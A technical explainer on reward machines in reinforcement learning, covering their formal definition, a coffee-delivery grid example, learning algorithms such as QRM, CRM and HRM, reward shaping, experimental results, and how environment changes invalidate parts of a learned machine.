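# Reward machines and how to revise them when the environment changes

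## What a reward machine is

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that specifies when a reinforcement learning agent earns reward. It has a small number of internal states and moves between them in response to events, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". At every step, it outputs a numerical reward. The internal state records how far the task has progressed, so a reward machine can express tasks in which the order of events matters.

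Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They observed that most learning algorithms treat the reward function as a black box that the agent can query but not inspect. Robots don't perceive reward in the world, so a programmer has to write the reward function, and there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. A reward machine is a format for specifying a reward function that shows the agent this structure.

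### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent improves its behaviour by trial and error. Everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the environment's state s and picks an action a. For a robot in a building, the state might be its position on the floor plan, and an action might be moving one cell north. The environment then passes to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r, which is a single number. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

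The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35 to the return. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Many algorithms find a good policy using Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted future reward from taking that action there and acting well afterwards.

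A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the condition that, given the current state and action, nothing earlier may affect what comes next. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If a task seems to violate the condition, the state is missing some of that information.

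### Why position alone is not enough

In a task from Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent in a small grid of rooms earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and then bringing it to the office. The agent moves in four directions, picks up coffee by stepping on the coffee machine's cell, and delivers it by stepping on the office cell. Some cells hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them.

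Suppose the environment state is only the agent's position. The reward function must then give the same reward every time the agent steps from the corridor into the office. If that reward is 1, the agent can earn it without carrying coffee, so the best policy is to skip the coffee. If it is 0, a delivery earns nothing. Splitting the reward between the coffee machine and the office does not help, because the agent can still earn the office share without visiting the coffee machine. The right reward for the step depends on what happened earlier, so it is non-Markovian.

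A policy based only on the agent's position has the same problem. Suppose the coffee machine is at the west end of a corridor and the office is at the east end. From the middle, the agent should go west before it has coffee and east afterwards, but the policy has to prescribe the same thing both times.

One fix is to add a "has coffee" flag to the state by hand, which works for this task. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove pointed out in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) that a rich enough state space can capture the history a reward depends on, but that designing one by hand is often difficult. They instead attached values to formulas of temporal logic, which has operators such as "eventually" and "until", and gave an algorithm that builds an equivalent MDP from the formulas. Reward machines serve a similar purpose, using an automaton instead of formulas.

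### The formal definition

Let P be a finite set of events, each true or false at any given step (papers call them propositions). A reward machine's input at each step is a label, the set of events that are true at that step. The set of all possible labels is 2^P, so three events allow eight labels. The detector is a labelling function L: S × A × S → 2^P that maps each of the agent's steps to a label.

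A *simple* reward machine, in the version of Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, consists of five things:

- U, a finite set of machine states;
- u₀, the initial machine state, which belongs to U;
- F, a set of terminal states outside U, which end the episode;
- δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F, the state-transition function;
- δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ, the reward function.

When the agent takes action a in s and arrives in s′, the labelling function produces a label σ = L(s, a, s′). The machine, currently in state u, outputs the reward δᵣ(u, σ) and moves to state δᵤ(u, σ).

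A simple reward machine is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output depends on both its current state and its current input. In a Moore machine, the output depends on the state alone. The 2020 paper's general definition is of the Moore kind, but each machine state outputs a reward function over (s, a, s′) instead of a number. While the robot carries coffee, for instance, such a machine could give each action a different penalty. Every simple machine is a special case of the general one, since the function in state u can return δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

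Definitions still vary from paper to paper. The original 2018 definition put reward functions on the transitions between machine states, and *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) keeps that form. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) instead uses numbers that depend on the machine state and label. *RM-VLM* (2026) assigns numbers to pairs of machine states and specifies one accepting state and one rejecting state. Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2* describes "task completion" machines, which give non-zero rewards only on entering a terminal state. The reward is positive if the state is accepting and negative (even −∞) if it is not.

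The choice between attaching rewards to labels and attaching a fixed number to each pair of machine states is mostly a matter of notation, but it can change how many states a machine needs. If each pair has a fixed reward, two labels that lead from u to the same u′ must earn the same reward. For example, if delivery at the front desk earns 1 and delivery at the back desk earns 2, a machine with rewards on labels can use a single "done" state for both, while a machine with fixed rewards on pairs needs two. The number of states a paper reports for a learned machine can therefore depend on which definition it uses.

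### The coffee task as a machine

Three events are enough: c (at the coffee machine), o (at the office) and d (on a decoration). The machine has two active states, u₀ for "no coffee" and u₁ for "coffee in hand", and two terminal states, "done" and "failed".

| Machine state | Condition on the label | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | d | failed | 0 |
| u₀ (no coffee) | c and not d | u₁ | 0 |
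| u₀ (no coffee) | neither c nor d | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee in hand) | d | failed | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee in hand) | o and not d | done | 1 |
| u₁ (coffee in hand) | neither o nor d | u₁ | 0 |

The six rows cover all sixteen combinations of two active states and eight labels, so the machine cannot get stuck. Its next state is also unambiguous, because no combination falls under two rows.

Now run a trace through it. The agent wanders into the office first, finds that this earns nothing, fetches coffee and comes back.

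| Step | Label | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | {o} | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | { } | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 4 | {c} | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | { } | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 6 | {o} | u₁ | done | 1 |

Steps 2 and 6 have the same label but different rewards because the machine is in a different state at each step. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An agent that skipped the detour and finished in four steps would get 0.9³, or about 0.73. Discounting therefore penalizes delay, even though the machine contains no explicit penalty for it.

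A second, shorter trace is {c}, { }, {d}. The machine goes from u₀ to u₁, stays there for a step, then moves to "failed" when the agent steps on a decoration. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, and the episode ends whether or not the agent has coffee.

The table follows the 2020 version of this machine. In the 2018 version, once the agent has coffee, any label that contains o earns the reward, even if it also contains d. No cell on the original grid is both an office and a decoration, so the two machines give identical rewards there, and no amount of experience on that grid could distinguish them. If a vase were placed in the office doorway, an agent arriving there with coffee would earn the reward only under the 2018 version.

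### Position plus machine state

The reward of the coffee task is non-Markovian over positions. Over pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of environment state and machine state it is Markovian. To see this, build a new MDP whose states are such pairs, the product of environment and machine. The actions stay the same. From ⟨s, u⟩ with u an active state, action a leads to ⟨s′, u′⟩ with probability

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

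and the reward for that step is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Nothing on the right-hand side of either expression refers to anything before the current pair. The environment draws s′ as it always did; the machine adds no randomness of its own, because u and the label fix u′ completely.

The step into the office now earns 0 from ⟨corridor, u₀⟩ and 1 from ⟨corridor, u₁⟩. The policy can also map ⟨corridor, u₀⟩ to "west" and ⟨corridor, u₁⟩ to "east". Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy for the product achieves the same expected return in the original task with its machine, and vice versa. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms therefore apply unchanged and keep any guarantees they have for ordinary MDPs.

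Tracking the machine state makes the state space larger. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses a version of the office grid with 15 × 11 = 165 positions. With two active machine states, there are 330 pairs of position and machine state to learn about, and with ten there would be 1,650. Much of the appeal of reward machines comes from algorithms that reduce this extra learning by using one step of experience to update the estimates for every machine state at once. The best known is QRM (Q-learning for reward machines).

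The agent also has to know u. It can keep track by running the machine on the labels it observes, but without the machine state, the reward again depends on history the agent can't see. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) tests the effect of this information on agents that had to visit lettered cells of a grid in a fixed order. One group saw the state of the automaton that issued the rewards. Another, trained with an earlier system named RMLGym, did not. Over 1,000 episodes, the first group learned the task and the second failed to learn it reliably. The first group also received small rewards for intermediate progress, but a variant without those rewards learned the task as well, so the difference came from seeing the machine state.

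### What a finite machine can and cannot express

A reward machine can distinguish two histories only if a finite automaton can. This means the reward can depend on which of finitely many *regular expressions* matches the history, where a regular expression is a pattern built from single symbols by sequence, choice and repetition. One machine in the 2018 paper has a loop and outputs 1 each time the agent completes a patrol of points A, B, C and D. Another allows a choice of order and rewards the agent for delivering coffee and mail, whichever it picks up first. Reward machines can also express prohibitions, as the decorations show.

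All of this assumes suitable labels, but whether a reward machine needs them depends on its definition. The general machine outputs functions that take s, a and s′ directly, so, as Toro Icarte and colleagues state, a machine with one state can express any Markovian reward function. A simple machine takes only labels as input, so it cannot express a reward for reaching a particular cell if no event marks that cell. Krug and Neider use this second definition, so they do not contradict the first result when they write that reward machines cannot represent even a Markovian task without an appropriate labelling function. They replace the labels on the transitions with formulas over the raw environment state, such as bounds on the agent's coordinates.

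The other limit is counting, and better labels of the ordinary kind do not remove it. Suppose people place some number of coffee orders, and the robot earns its reward if it then makes exactly that many deliveries. If the number never exceeds ten, about twenty active states are enough, one for each number of orders so far and one for each number of deliveries left. If the number has no upper bound, no finite machine works. Suppose one did, with n states in all. Consider its state after 1 order, after 2 orders, and so on up to n + 1 orders. There are more counts than states, so two different counts, i and j, must leave the machine in the same state. It then behaves identically in both cases, so it rewards i deliveries either after both i orders and j orders or after neither, when it should reward them only after i orders.

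*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) contrasts reward machines with linear temporal logic, which can express conditions on infinite sequences, such as "visit the office again and again, forever". A reward machine without terminal states can issue rewards forever, but each reward depends on the finite history up to that step, which can't settle whether such a condition holds.

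Several extensions add memory. Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, attach counters that transitions can raise, lower and test for zero. In their example, the agent must observe A some number of times, then B, then C as many times as A, which takes one counter and two active states. Two counters are enough to match the power of a Turing machine, which can run any computer program. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, instead add a stack, which is less powerful than two counters but suits tasks such as leaving a maze by retracing one's route. They argue that counters can make the product very large, because it needs separate states for every counter value the policy might encounter. A policy that sees the whole stack has the same problem, but in the maze the agent needs to see only the top symbol.

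Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Numeric Reward Machines*, add numbers such as the distance to a target. One of their machines outputs the negative distance as the reward at each step; another gives a fixed bonus r for each step that brings the agent closer, plus R on arrival. On a map where every move approaches one of two targets, the agent can earn more by pacing back and forth than by arriving unless r is below R(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for R = 1 and γ = 0.9. Donnelly and colleagues use the Runtime Monitoring Language, designed for checking running software, whose variables can store a value from one event and use it later. Their agents learned a task in which a cell displays a number N and the agent must later visit another cell N times, for every N up to 10. Counting automata failed above 3, but only because the experimenters had not defined events for higher values, so the result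 reflects the work needed to specify the task more than the ability to learn it. Unbounded stored values can give the monitor infinitely many states, and then the usual convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate value for every state and action, no longer applies.

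## How an agent learns a policy from a given machine

An agent that has the correct reward machine can tell which events earn reward, but it does not yet know which actions cause them, so it still has to learn a policy from experience. Pairs of environment state and machine state are the states of an ordinary MDP, so the agent can use any standard learning algorithm. Most work on reward machines builds on Q-learning.

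### Q-learning over pairs of states

Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, a) for each action in each state and revises one estimate after every step:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the brackets form the target, which is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to current estimates. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. With α = 1, the target replaces the old estimate. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r alone. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one so that it keeps trying alternatives.

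The target uses the estimated value of the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. Q-learning can therefore learn the best policy from steps that a different policy chose, which is called *off-policy* learning. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the estimates converge to the optimal Q-values.

The simplest way to use a reward machine is to store an estimate q(s, u, a) for each pair ⟨s, u⟩ and run Q-learning unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this the cross-product baseline. It eventually finds an optimal policy, but the agent learns from each step only about the machine state it was in. For example, walking to the office a hundred times without coffee doesn't improve the agent's estimates for walking there with coffee.

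### Updating every machine state from one step

QRM removes this waste. When the agent moves from s to s′ and the labelling function returns the label σ, the machine's own tables give the reward and the next machine state that this step would have produced from any machine state. QRM therefore makes one update for every machine state ū, with ū′ = δᵤ(ū, σ):

q_ū(s, a) ← q_ū(s, a) + α [ δᵣ(ū, σ) + γ max_a′ q_ū′(s′, a′) − q_ū(s, a) ]

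Only one of these updates describes what really happened. The others are *counterfactual experiences*.

Suppose a corridor has five cells, from west to east: the coffee machine, cells 1, 2 and 3, and the office. All Q-values start at 0, α is 1 and γ is 0.9. The agent starts in cell 1 without coffee and walks east. When it steps from cell 3 into the office, the real experience, in machine state u₀ ("no coffee"), has a reward of 0. The counterfactual experience, in u₁ ("coffee in hand"), has a reward of 1 and ends the task, so the Q-value of "east" in cell 3 under u₁ becomes 1. On the second walk, the Q-value of "east" in cell 2 under u₁ becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and on the third walk, the Q-value of "east" in cell 1 under u₁ becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

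| Q-value of "east" under u₁ | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first walk | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the second walk | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After the third walk | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent has learned to deliver coffee from all three cells without ever having carried any. Once it picks some up, it only has to wander back to cell 1, and from there it can follow its Q-values to the office. On its second trip to the coffee machine, the Q-value of going west from cell 1 without coffee becomes correct, at 0.9⁴ or about 0.66. With plain Q-learning, each delivery by the direct route passes the value back only one step, so the same estimate becomes correct on the fifth trip.

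The original version of QRM also shares experience between tasks. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of an agent with three machines for the office grid, with 4, 4 and 5 states. It keeps 13 sets of Q-values, one per state, and updates all of them at every step, so an agent that passes the office while patrolling gets better at delivering coffee. If there are too many sets to update all at once, it can update a random subset.

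Their later formulation, *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM), generates the same experiences but feeds them to a single learner that takes the machine state as part of its input. In the tabular case, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, deep QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains one network for all of them and needs only a small change to existing off-policy code. On a task with moving balls, the two performed about equally well, but CRM needed 3 layers of 1,024 units, while QRM used 6 layers of 64.

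In the tabular case, both converge to an optimal policy under the same conditions as Q-learning. The environment draws s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) regardless of the machine state, so a counterfactual experience has the same distribution as a real one from ⟨s, ū⟩. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning therefore applies directly. Krug and Neider use the same argument for their machines with formulas over the raw environment state. Neither QRM nor Q-learning has this guarantee with neural networks.

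The proof assumes that the machine is correct, because the counterfactual rewards come from the machine and not from observation. It also assumes that the environment behaves the same way in every machine state, which is not always true. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) describe a delivery task in which boxes disappear from the grid once the agent collects them. After the agent has taken box 1, stepping on its old cell no longer triggers the event "box 1". A counterfactual experience for the machine state "box 1 not yet collected" would then teach the agent that this cell is empty, which is false in that state. They therefore generate counterfactual experiences only for machine states that the agent can still reach, so the agent gets fewer such experiences as the task goes on.

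The same idea extends to other kinds of memory. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines so that a task can include deadlines. It also generates counterfactual experiences for other clock readings. In a taxi task and a frozen-lake task, this significantly raised returns and shortened episodes.

### One sub-policy per transition

The agent can also use the machine to divide the task into learning how to cause each transition and learning which transition to aim for. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this *hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines* (HRM). For each pair of machine states u and v with a transition from u to v, the agent learns a sub-policy, or *option*, which runs until the machine leaves u or the episode ends. The agent trains the option on the machine's reward plus a bonus when the machine moves to v and, optionally, a penalty when it moves to any other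 state. A high-level policy picks the next option based on the current environment state and machine state. If the task is to bring both coffee and mail to the office, for example, this policy can learn to fetch whichever is closer first.

HRM often learns quickly because each sub-policy has a nearby goal. The sub-policies also learn in parallel, from the same counterfactual experiences as in QRM. But HRM can settle on a worse policy, even in the tabular case, because each sub-policy is trained to cause its own transition as fast as possible, regardless of what comes next.

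Suppose there are two coffee machines. One is 3 steps from the start and 10 steps from the office; the other is 5 steps from the start and 4 from the office. The best route uses the second machine and takes 9 steps, for a return of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The sub-policy for "get coffee" earns its bonus sooner at the first machine, so the agent goes there instead, taking 13 steps for a return of about 0.28. The high-level policy can't correct this because both coffee machines move the reward machine from u₀ to u₁ and therefore belong to the same option.

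Further training does not help either, since the sub-policy is already optimal for its goal. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) gives the first bounds on how fast hierarchical learning with reward machines converges when the objective is the average reward per step. The expected error falls roughly as 1/√k after k updates, so halving it takes about four times as many updates. However, the estimates converge to the best way to choose among the given options, which may still be worse than the best policy overall.

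### Shaping the reward

The coffee task gives a plain Q-learner nothing to learn from until its first delivery. *Reward shaping* adds extra rewards along the way. Carelessly chosen extras can change which policy is best, but Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that extras of the following form never do:

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Potential-based reward shaping uses a *potential* Φ, which assigns a number to each state. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. When these discounted additions are summed over an episode, all the potentials cancel except those of the first and last states. If every terminal state has potential 0, the sum is −Φ(initial state) for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

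Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, compute potentials from the machine alone. They pretend that the agent can choose any label it likes at each step and work out the best return from each machine state by *value iteration*. This starts with v(u) = 0 everywhere and repeats the update

v(u) ← max_σ [ δᵣ(u, σ) + γ v(δᵤ(u, σ)) ]

until nothing changes. For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, this gives v(u₁) = 1, because one label is enough to finish, and v(u₀) = 0.9. The potential is the negative of this value: −0.9 for u₀, −1 for u₁ and 0 for both terminal states.

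| Transition | Original reward | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ to u₀ (still no coffee) | 0 | 0.09 |
| u₀ to u₁ (picks up coffee) | 0 | 0 |
| u₀ to failed | 0 | 0.9 |
| u₁ to u₁ (still carrying coffee) | 0 | 0.1 |
| u₁ to done | 1 | 1 |
| u₁ to failed | 0 | 1 |

With these numbers, breaking a decoration is still exactly as bad as never delivering coffee, even though it earns 0.9 immediately and picking up coffee earns nothing. An agent that wanders forever without coffee also collects 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + … = 0.9, and an agent that delivers coffee collects 0.9 plus its ordinary return. The method can't give "failed" a less attractive potential than "done", because the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

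*Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020) instead uses a positive potential, γ raised to the number of transitions left before the goal. In the coffee task, this subtracts 0.081 from the reward for each step of waiting without coffee and 0.09 for each step with it. As before, picking up coffee doesn't change the reward. Both versions count transitions in the reward machine and ignore the floor plan, so the potential is the same whether the coffee machine is next door or at the far end of the building.

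*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that a Q-learner with shaping behaves exactly like one without shaping that has Φ added to its initial Q-values. Toro Icarte and colleagues started all Q-values at 2 in their 2022 grid experiments. With that initialization, shaping in the coffee task is equivalent to starting at 1.1 in u₀ and 1.0 in u₁. No true Q-value in this task exceeds 1, so shaping reduces the initial overestimates, which may explain part of its benefit there.

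### The experiments of 2018 and 2022

In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM with plain Q-learning over the product and with two hierarchical learners. One had an option for each event, such as "reach the coffee machine". The other also used the reward machine to rule out options that could not lead to reward.

The experiments used three environments. On the office grid, the agents learned four tasks over 50,000 steps, in 30 independent trials. QRM soon solved all four optimally, the hierarchical learners settled on worse policies, and Q-learning did not find an optimal policy within the 50,000 steps. The second was a grid modelled on Minecraft, with ten crafting tasks such as "get wood and iron in any order, then use the factory". QRM again did best on ten random maps. The third, "water world", is a box of bouncing coloured balls that the agent has to touch in certain orders. Positions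 and speeds are real numbers, so all the learners used neural networks. QRM clearly outperformed the others, even though it no longer had its convergence guarantee.

Camacho and colleagues later reran the experiments in these three environments with shaping added to QRM. Shaping sped up learning on both grids but not in water world.

The 2018 experiments had two weaknesses, which the same group addressed in the 2022 journal version of their 2020 paper. First, the agents always learned several tasks at once, which led some readers to think that QRM helped only in that setting. Second, the experiments scored policies by discounted return, which falls sharply with small delays. With γ = 0.9, a policy that takes 104 steps when the best takes 100 scores 0.66. By average reward per step, the measure used in 2022, it scores 0.96.

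The new experiments largely confirmed the old ones. CRM also beat plain Q-learning on single tasks, though its margin on the office grid was smaller than with four tasks. HRM usually learned faster at first and then levelled off below CRM. Shaping helped CRM and Q-learning on the grids but made HRM worse under most settings, for reasons the experimenters could not identify. Shaping made every method worse in water world with several tasks.

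The most informative tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot with six joints. In the first task, the robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. In 1,000 steps, the robot averaged 9 laps with CRM and about 6 with HRM. The HRM robot ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, while the CRM robot learned to brake beforehand. The baseline learner did no better than random, even after 30 million steps.

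Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second task to favour HRM. The robot had to run past a line of markers, with a reward only at the last one. HRM reached the end in under 90 steps, while CRM took 120 in its better runs and was unreliable. Counterfactual experiences add little in this task because only the final marker earns a reward, whatever the machine state. In the first task, a robot heading for one point may pass the other, which gives a counterfactual reward. CRM's advantage therefore depends on whether the agent tends to do things by accident that would earn a reward in another machine state.

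All these comparisons measure steps in the environment, not computing time. On a single office task, plain Q-learning took 2.5 seconds, CRM 11.9 and HRM 16.1. With ten crafting tasks at once, they took 1.3, 49 and 62 minutes respectively. CRM's extra computing time is worthwhile when experience is hard to collect, as with a physical robot, but less so when a fast simulator can generate it quickly.

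*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) introduces QR-MaxRM, which learns from less experience than QRM. It estimates the environment's transition probabilities by counting and then plans with them. These probabilities don't depend on the machine state, so one set of counts serves all machine states. On office-grid tasks with a known machine, QR-MaxRM needed two orders of magnitude less experience than the best earlier methods, and in one case three.

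Theoretical results also favor using the machine's structure. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) bounds an agent's *regret*, the reward it loses over T steps compared with an optimal policy. Write O for the number of environment states, A for actions, Q for machine states and E for the number of relevant labels per machine state. For a learner that treats the product as an ordinary MDP, the bound grows with QO√(AT). For one of the paper's algorithms that uses the machine's structure, it grows with √((Q²E + O²A)T). With 165 positions, four actions, ten machine states and eight labels, the factors in front of √T are 3,300 and about 330. The factor shrinks about tenfold, close to the number of machine states, as one would expect if the agent learns the floor plan once instead of ten times. These are worst-case guarantees,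 so the difference in practice can be larger or smaller.

### Tasks whose parts can come in any order

Sharing experience doesn't reduce the size of the machine. If a task has n parts that the agent may complete in any order, the machine has to record which parts are done. That takes one machine state for each subset of the parts, or 2ⁿ in all. Delivering coffee to ten offices therefore takes about 1,000 machine states. On a grid of 165 positions, the agent has to learn about nearly 170,000 pairs of position and machine state, and QRM makes about 1,000 updates at every step, one for each machine state.

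Levina and colleagues (2025) address this problem in two stages. They first label each machine state with its *agenda*, the set of parts still to do, together with its depth in the machine and the current objective. States with the same label have the same future, so the agent can merge them. Then they split each remaining state into *coupled* states, one for each part on the agenda, and treat the agent as being in all of them at once.

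Each coupled state concerns just one part, such as "reach box 2", so the agent needs only one sub-policy per part. Ten offices require ten sub-policies instead of a thousand. A separate table stores the estimated number of steps needed to finish the whole task from each coupled state, and the agent picks the part with the lowest estimate. In an example with two boxes, the whole task takes 10 steps if the agent starts with box 2 and 12 if it starts with box 1, so it goes to box 2 first. This table still grows quickly with the number of parts, but it stores one number per state instead of a Q-value for every position and action.

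A sub-policy trained only to reach its own goal may reach it quickly but make the whole episode longer, as can happen in HRM. The learning algorithm, QCoRM, avoids this by delaying the reward for each part until the episode ends. The agent gets the full reward for a part only if the episode was as short as the best so far. It gets less if rushing the part made the episode longer. Levina and colleagues prove that in the tabular case this preserves the optimal policy, provided that the rewards along the way are never positive.

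Experiments compared QCoRM with QRM-style learners, HRM and DiRL, an earlier method that learns sub-policies from a task specification. Each run was limited to a million steps and 40 hours, and was repeated with ten random seeds.

- On 10 × 10 grids with two to eight boxes, HRM was fastest with two boxes but failed with eight. QCoRM found an optimal policy in both cases. Ordinary reward machines for more than five boxes did not fit in memory.
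- With coffee deliveries to two to six offices, QCoRM learned fastest and HRM settled on worse policies.
- In water world, with two to five balls to touch, QCoRM again learned fastest. When the experimenters replaced the delayed reward with a fixed reward of 1 per part, it settled on worse policies.
- With HalfCheetah, QCoRM started more slowly than CRM when there were three positions to reach, because it learns from its most useful experiences only after each episode. With four positions, it was the only method that succeeded.

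The running time of QCoRM grew linearly with the number of parts, while that of CRM and HRM grew exponentially. The experiments were limited because the agent always started from the same place. QCoRM's table for choosing the order uses the machine state but not the agent's position, so it holds one preferred order for each set of remaining parts. That order could not be right for every starting position, because the best first office depends on where the agent is. HRM's high-level policy does take the position into account.

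### What the agent has stored after training

A trained agent holds several kinds of data, and an edit to the machine may invalidate any of them.

The agent mainly stores Q-values, either in a separate table or network for each machine state or in one network that takes the machine state as an input. Hierarchical agents also store sub-policies and a high-level policy, and QCoRM also stores a table of remaining steps. The Q-values of different machine states depend on each other. In the corridor example, the Q-value of 0.66 for going west without coffee came entirely from Q-values for the state "coffee in hand".

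Agents with neural networks also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences that they sample at random for training. With CRM, each entry consists of s, u, a, r, s′ and u′. The agent chose a, the environment supplied s and s′, and the reward machine supplied u, r and u′. Because the machine can compute r and u′ for any u, one real step can produce several entries, some with rewards that the agent never received.

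Shaping changes the Q-values the agent learns. A shaped Q-value equals the ordinary one minus the potential Φ(u), so the 0.66 in the corridor becomes about 1.56. Value iteration can quickly recompute the potentials for an edited machine, but if the agent combines them with its old Q-values, each of those values will be off by the change in potential, even where the best policy is still the same.

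## Which changes in the environment break a reward machine

An agent with a reward machine relies on five components: the set of events, the labelling function, the machine's transition function, the machine's reward function and the learned policy. A change in the environment usually makes only some of them wrong. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) defines several of these components separately. It uses *labelled reward machine* for a machine paired with a labelling function, and *reward machine model* for a machine without its reward outputs.

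### Five changes to the coffee task

Suppose the agent has mastered the coffee task, and then one thing changes. The entries below follow from the definitions, not from an experiment. For the mail task, we assume the robot already has a mail detector. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) describes a mail event as part of the usual office grid.

| Change | What becomes wrong | What stays right |
|---|---|---|
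| Furniture blocks a corridor | Q-values and policy | Events, labelling function and the whole machine |
| The coffee detector also fires at the tea machine | Labelling function | The machine, as a description of what the true events earn |
| A delivery earns 0.5 instead of 1 | One entry of the reward function; the Q-values | Events, labelling function, transitions and, in this task, the policy |
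| The agent must deliver mail too | Transition function, number of machine states, policy | Events and labelling function |
| A delivery counts only after a stop at a new badge reader, for which the agent has no event | Set of events, and with it the labelling function, transitions and policy | The detectors for coffee, office and decorations |

The blocked corridor changes the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which aren't part of the machine. The agent has to learn a detour, but QRM can learn it for all machine states at once, because the corridor is blocked whether or not the robot has coffee. A new action, such as riding a lift, also leaves the machine intact, though the agent needs Q-values for it.

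*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) notes that changes in rewards or actions may make the old policy and Q-values suboptimal. The cut to 0.5 halves every Q-value, so the 0.66 for going west without coffee becomes 0.33, but the old policy is still optimal because the best action in each state stays the same. But if the agent could instead end the episode by delivering a parcel for 0.8, the cut could make the parcel the better choice.

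The mail requirement makes the machine larger. If the agent must bring both items to the office together, the machine needs four active states instead of two: nothing in hand, coffee only, mail only and both. If the agent may deliver them on separate trips, each item can be waiting, in hand or delivered, giving nine combinations, eight of them active.

### When no machine fits

A reward machine can fit a finite set of traces unless two of them have identical labels up to some step and different rewards at that step. The machine is deterministic, so it can't output both rewards. If no such pair exists, a machine with one state for each distinct sequence of labels fits all the traces.

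After the reward cut or the mail requirement, new traces conflict with old ones but not with each other, so some edited machine fits all the new traces. The faulty coffee detector and the badge reader are worse because new traces can conflict with each other. With the faulty detector, the reward for the trace {c}, {o} is 1 if the robot visited the coffee machine and 0 if it visited the tea machine. Adding states to the machine doesn't help, so the agent needs a better detector or a new event.

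A single wrong label can break a reward machine. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a coffee task on a grid with two rows of five cells. The coffee is in the second cell of the top row, and the office is in the fourth cell of the bottom row. The second and third cells of the bottom row hold obstacles, which the robot must avoid. If the sensor wrongly reports an obstacle in the harmless cell directly above the office, two different routes can produce the same labels. After fetching the coffee and moving one cell east, the robot can reach the office through the harmless cell or through the real obstacle below. Both routes produce the labels {c}, { }, {obstacle}, {o}, but only the route through the harmless cell earns the reward.

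Other labelling errors are harmless. In another example from Verginis and colleagues, the robot may bring either coffee or water, and the sensor reports coffee where there is water. A machine can still fit every trace because the task treats the two drinks alike. Editing the machine can compensate for some other errors. If the coffee and mail detectors swapped outputs, swapping the two events in the machine would make every prediction correct again.

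When no machine fits, a learner may spend a long time searching for one. Verginis and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm that started with random beliefs about the labels and never corrected them. They had to drop 12 of 75 floor plans because the search took unreasonably long.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

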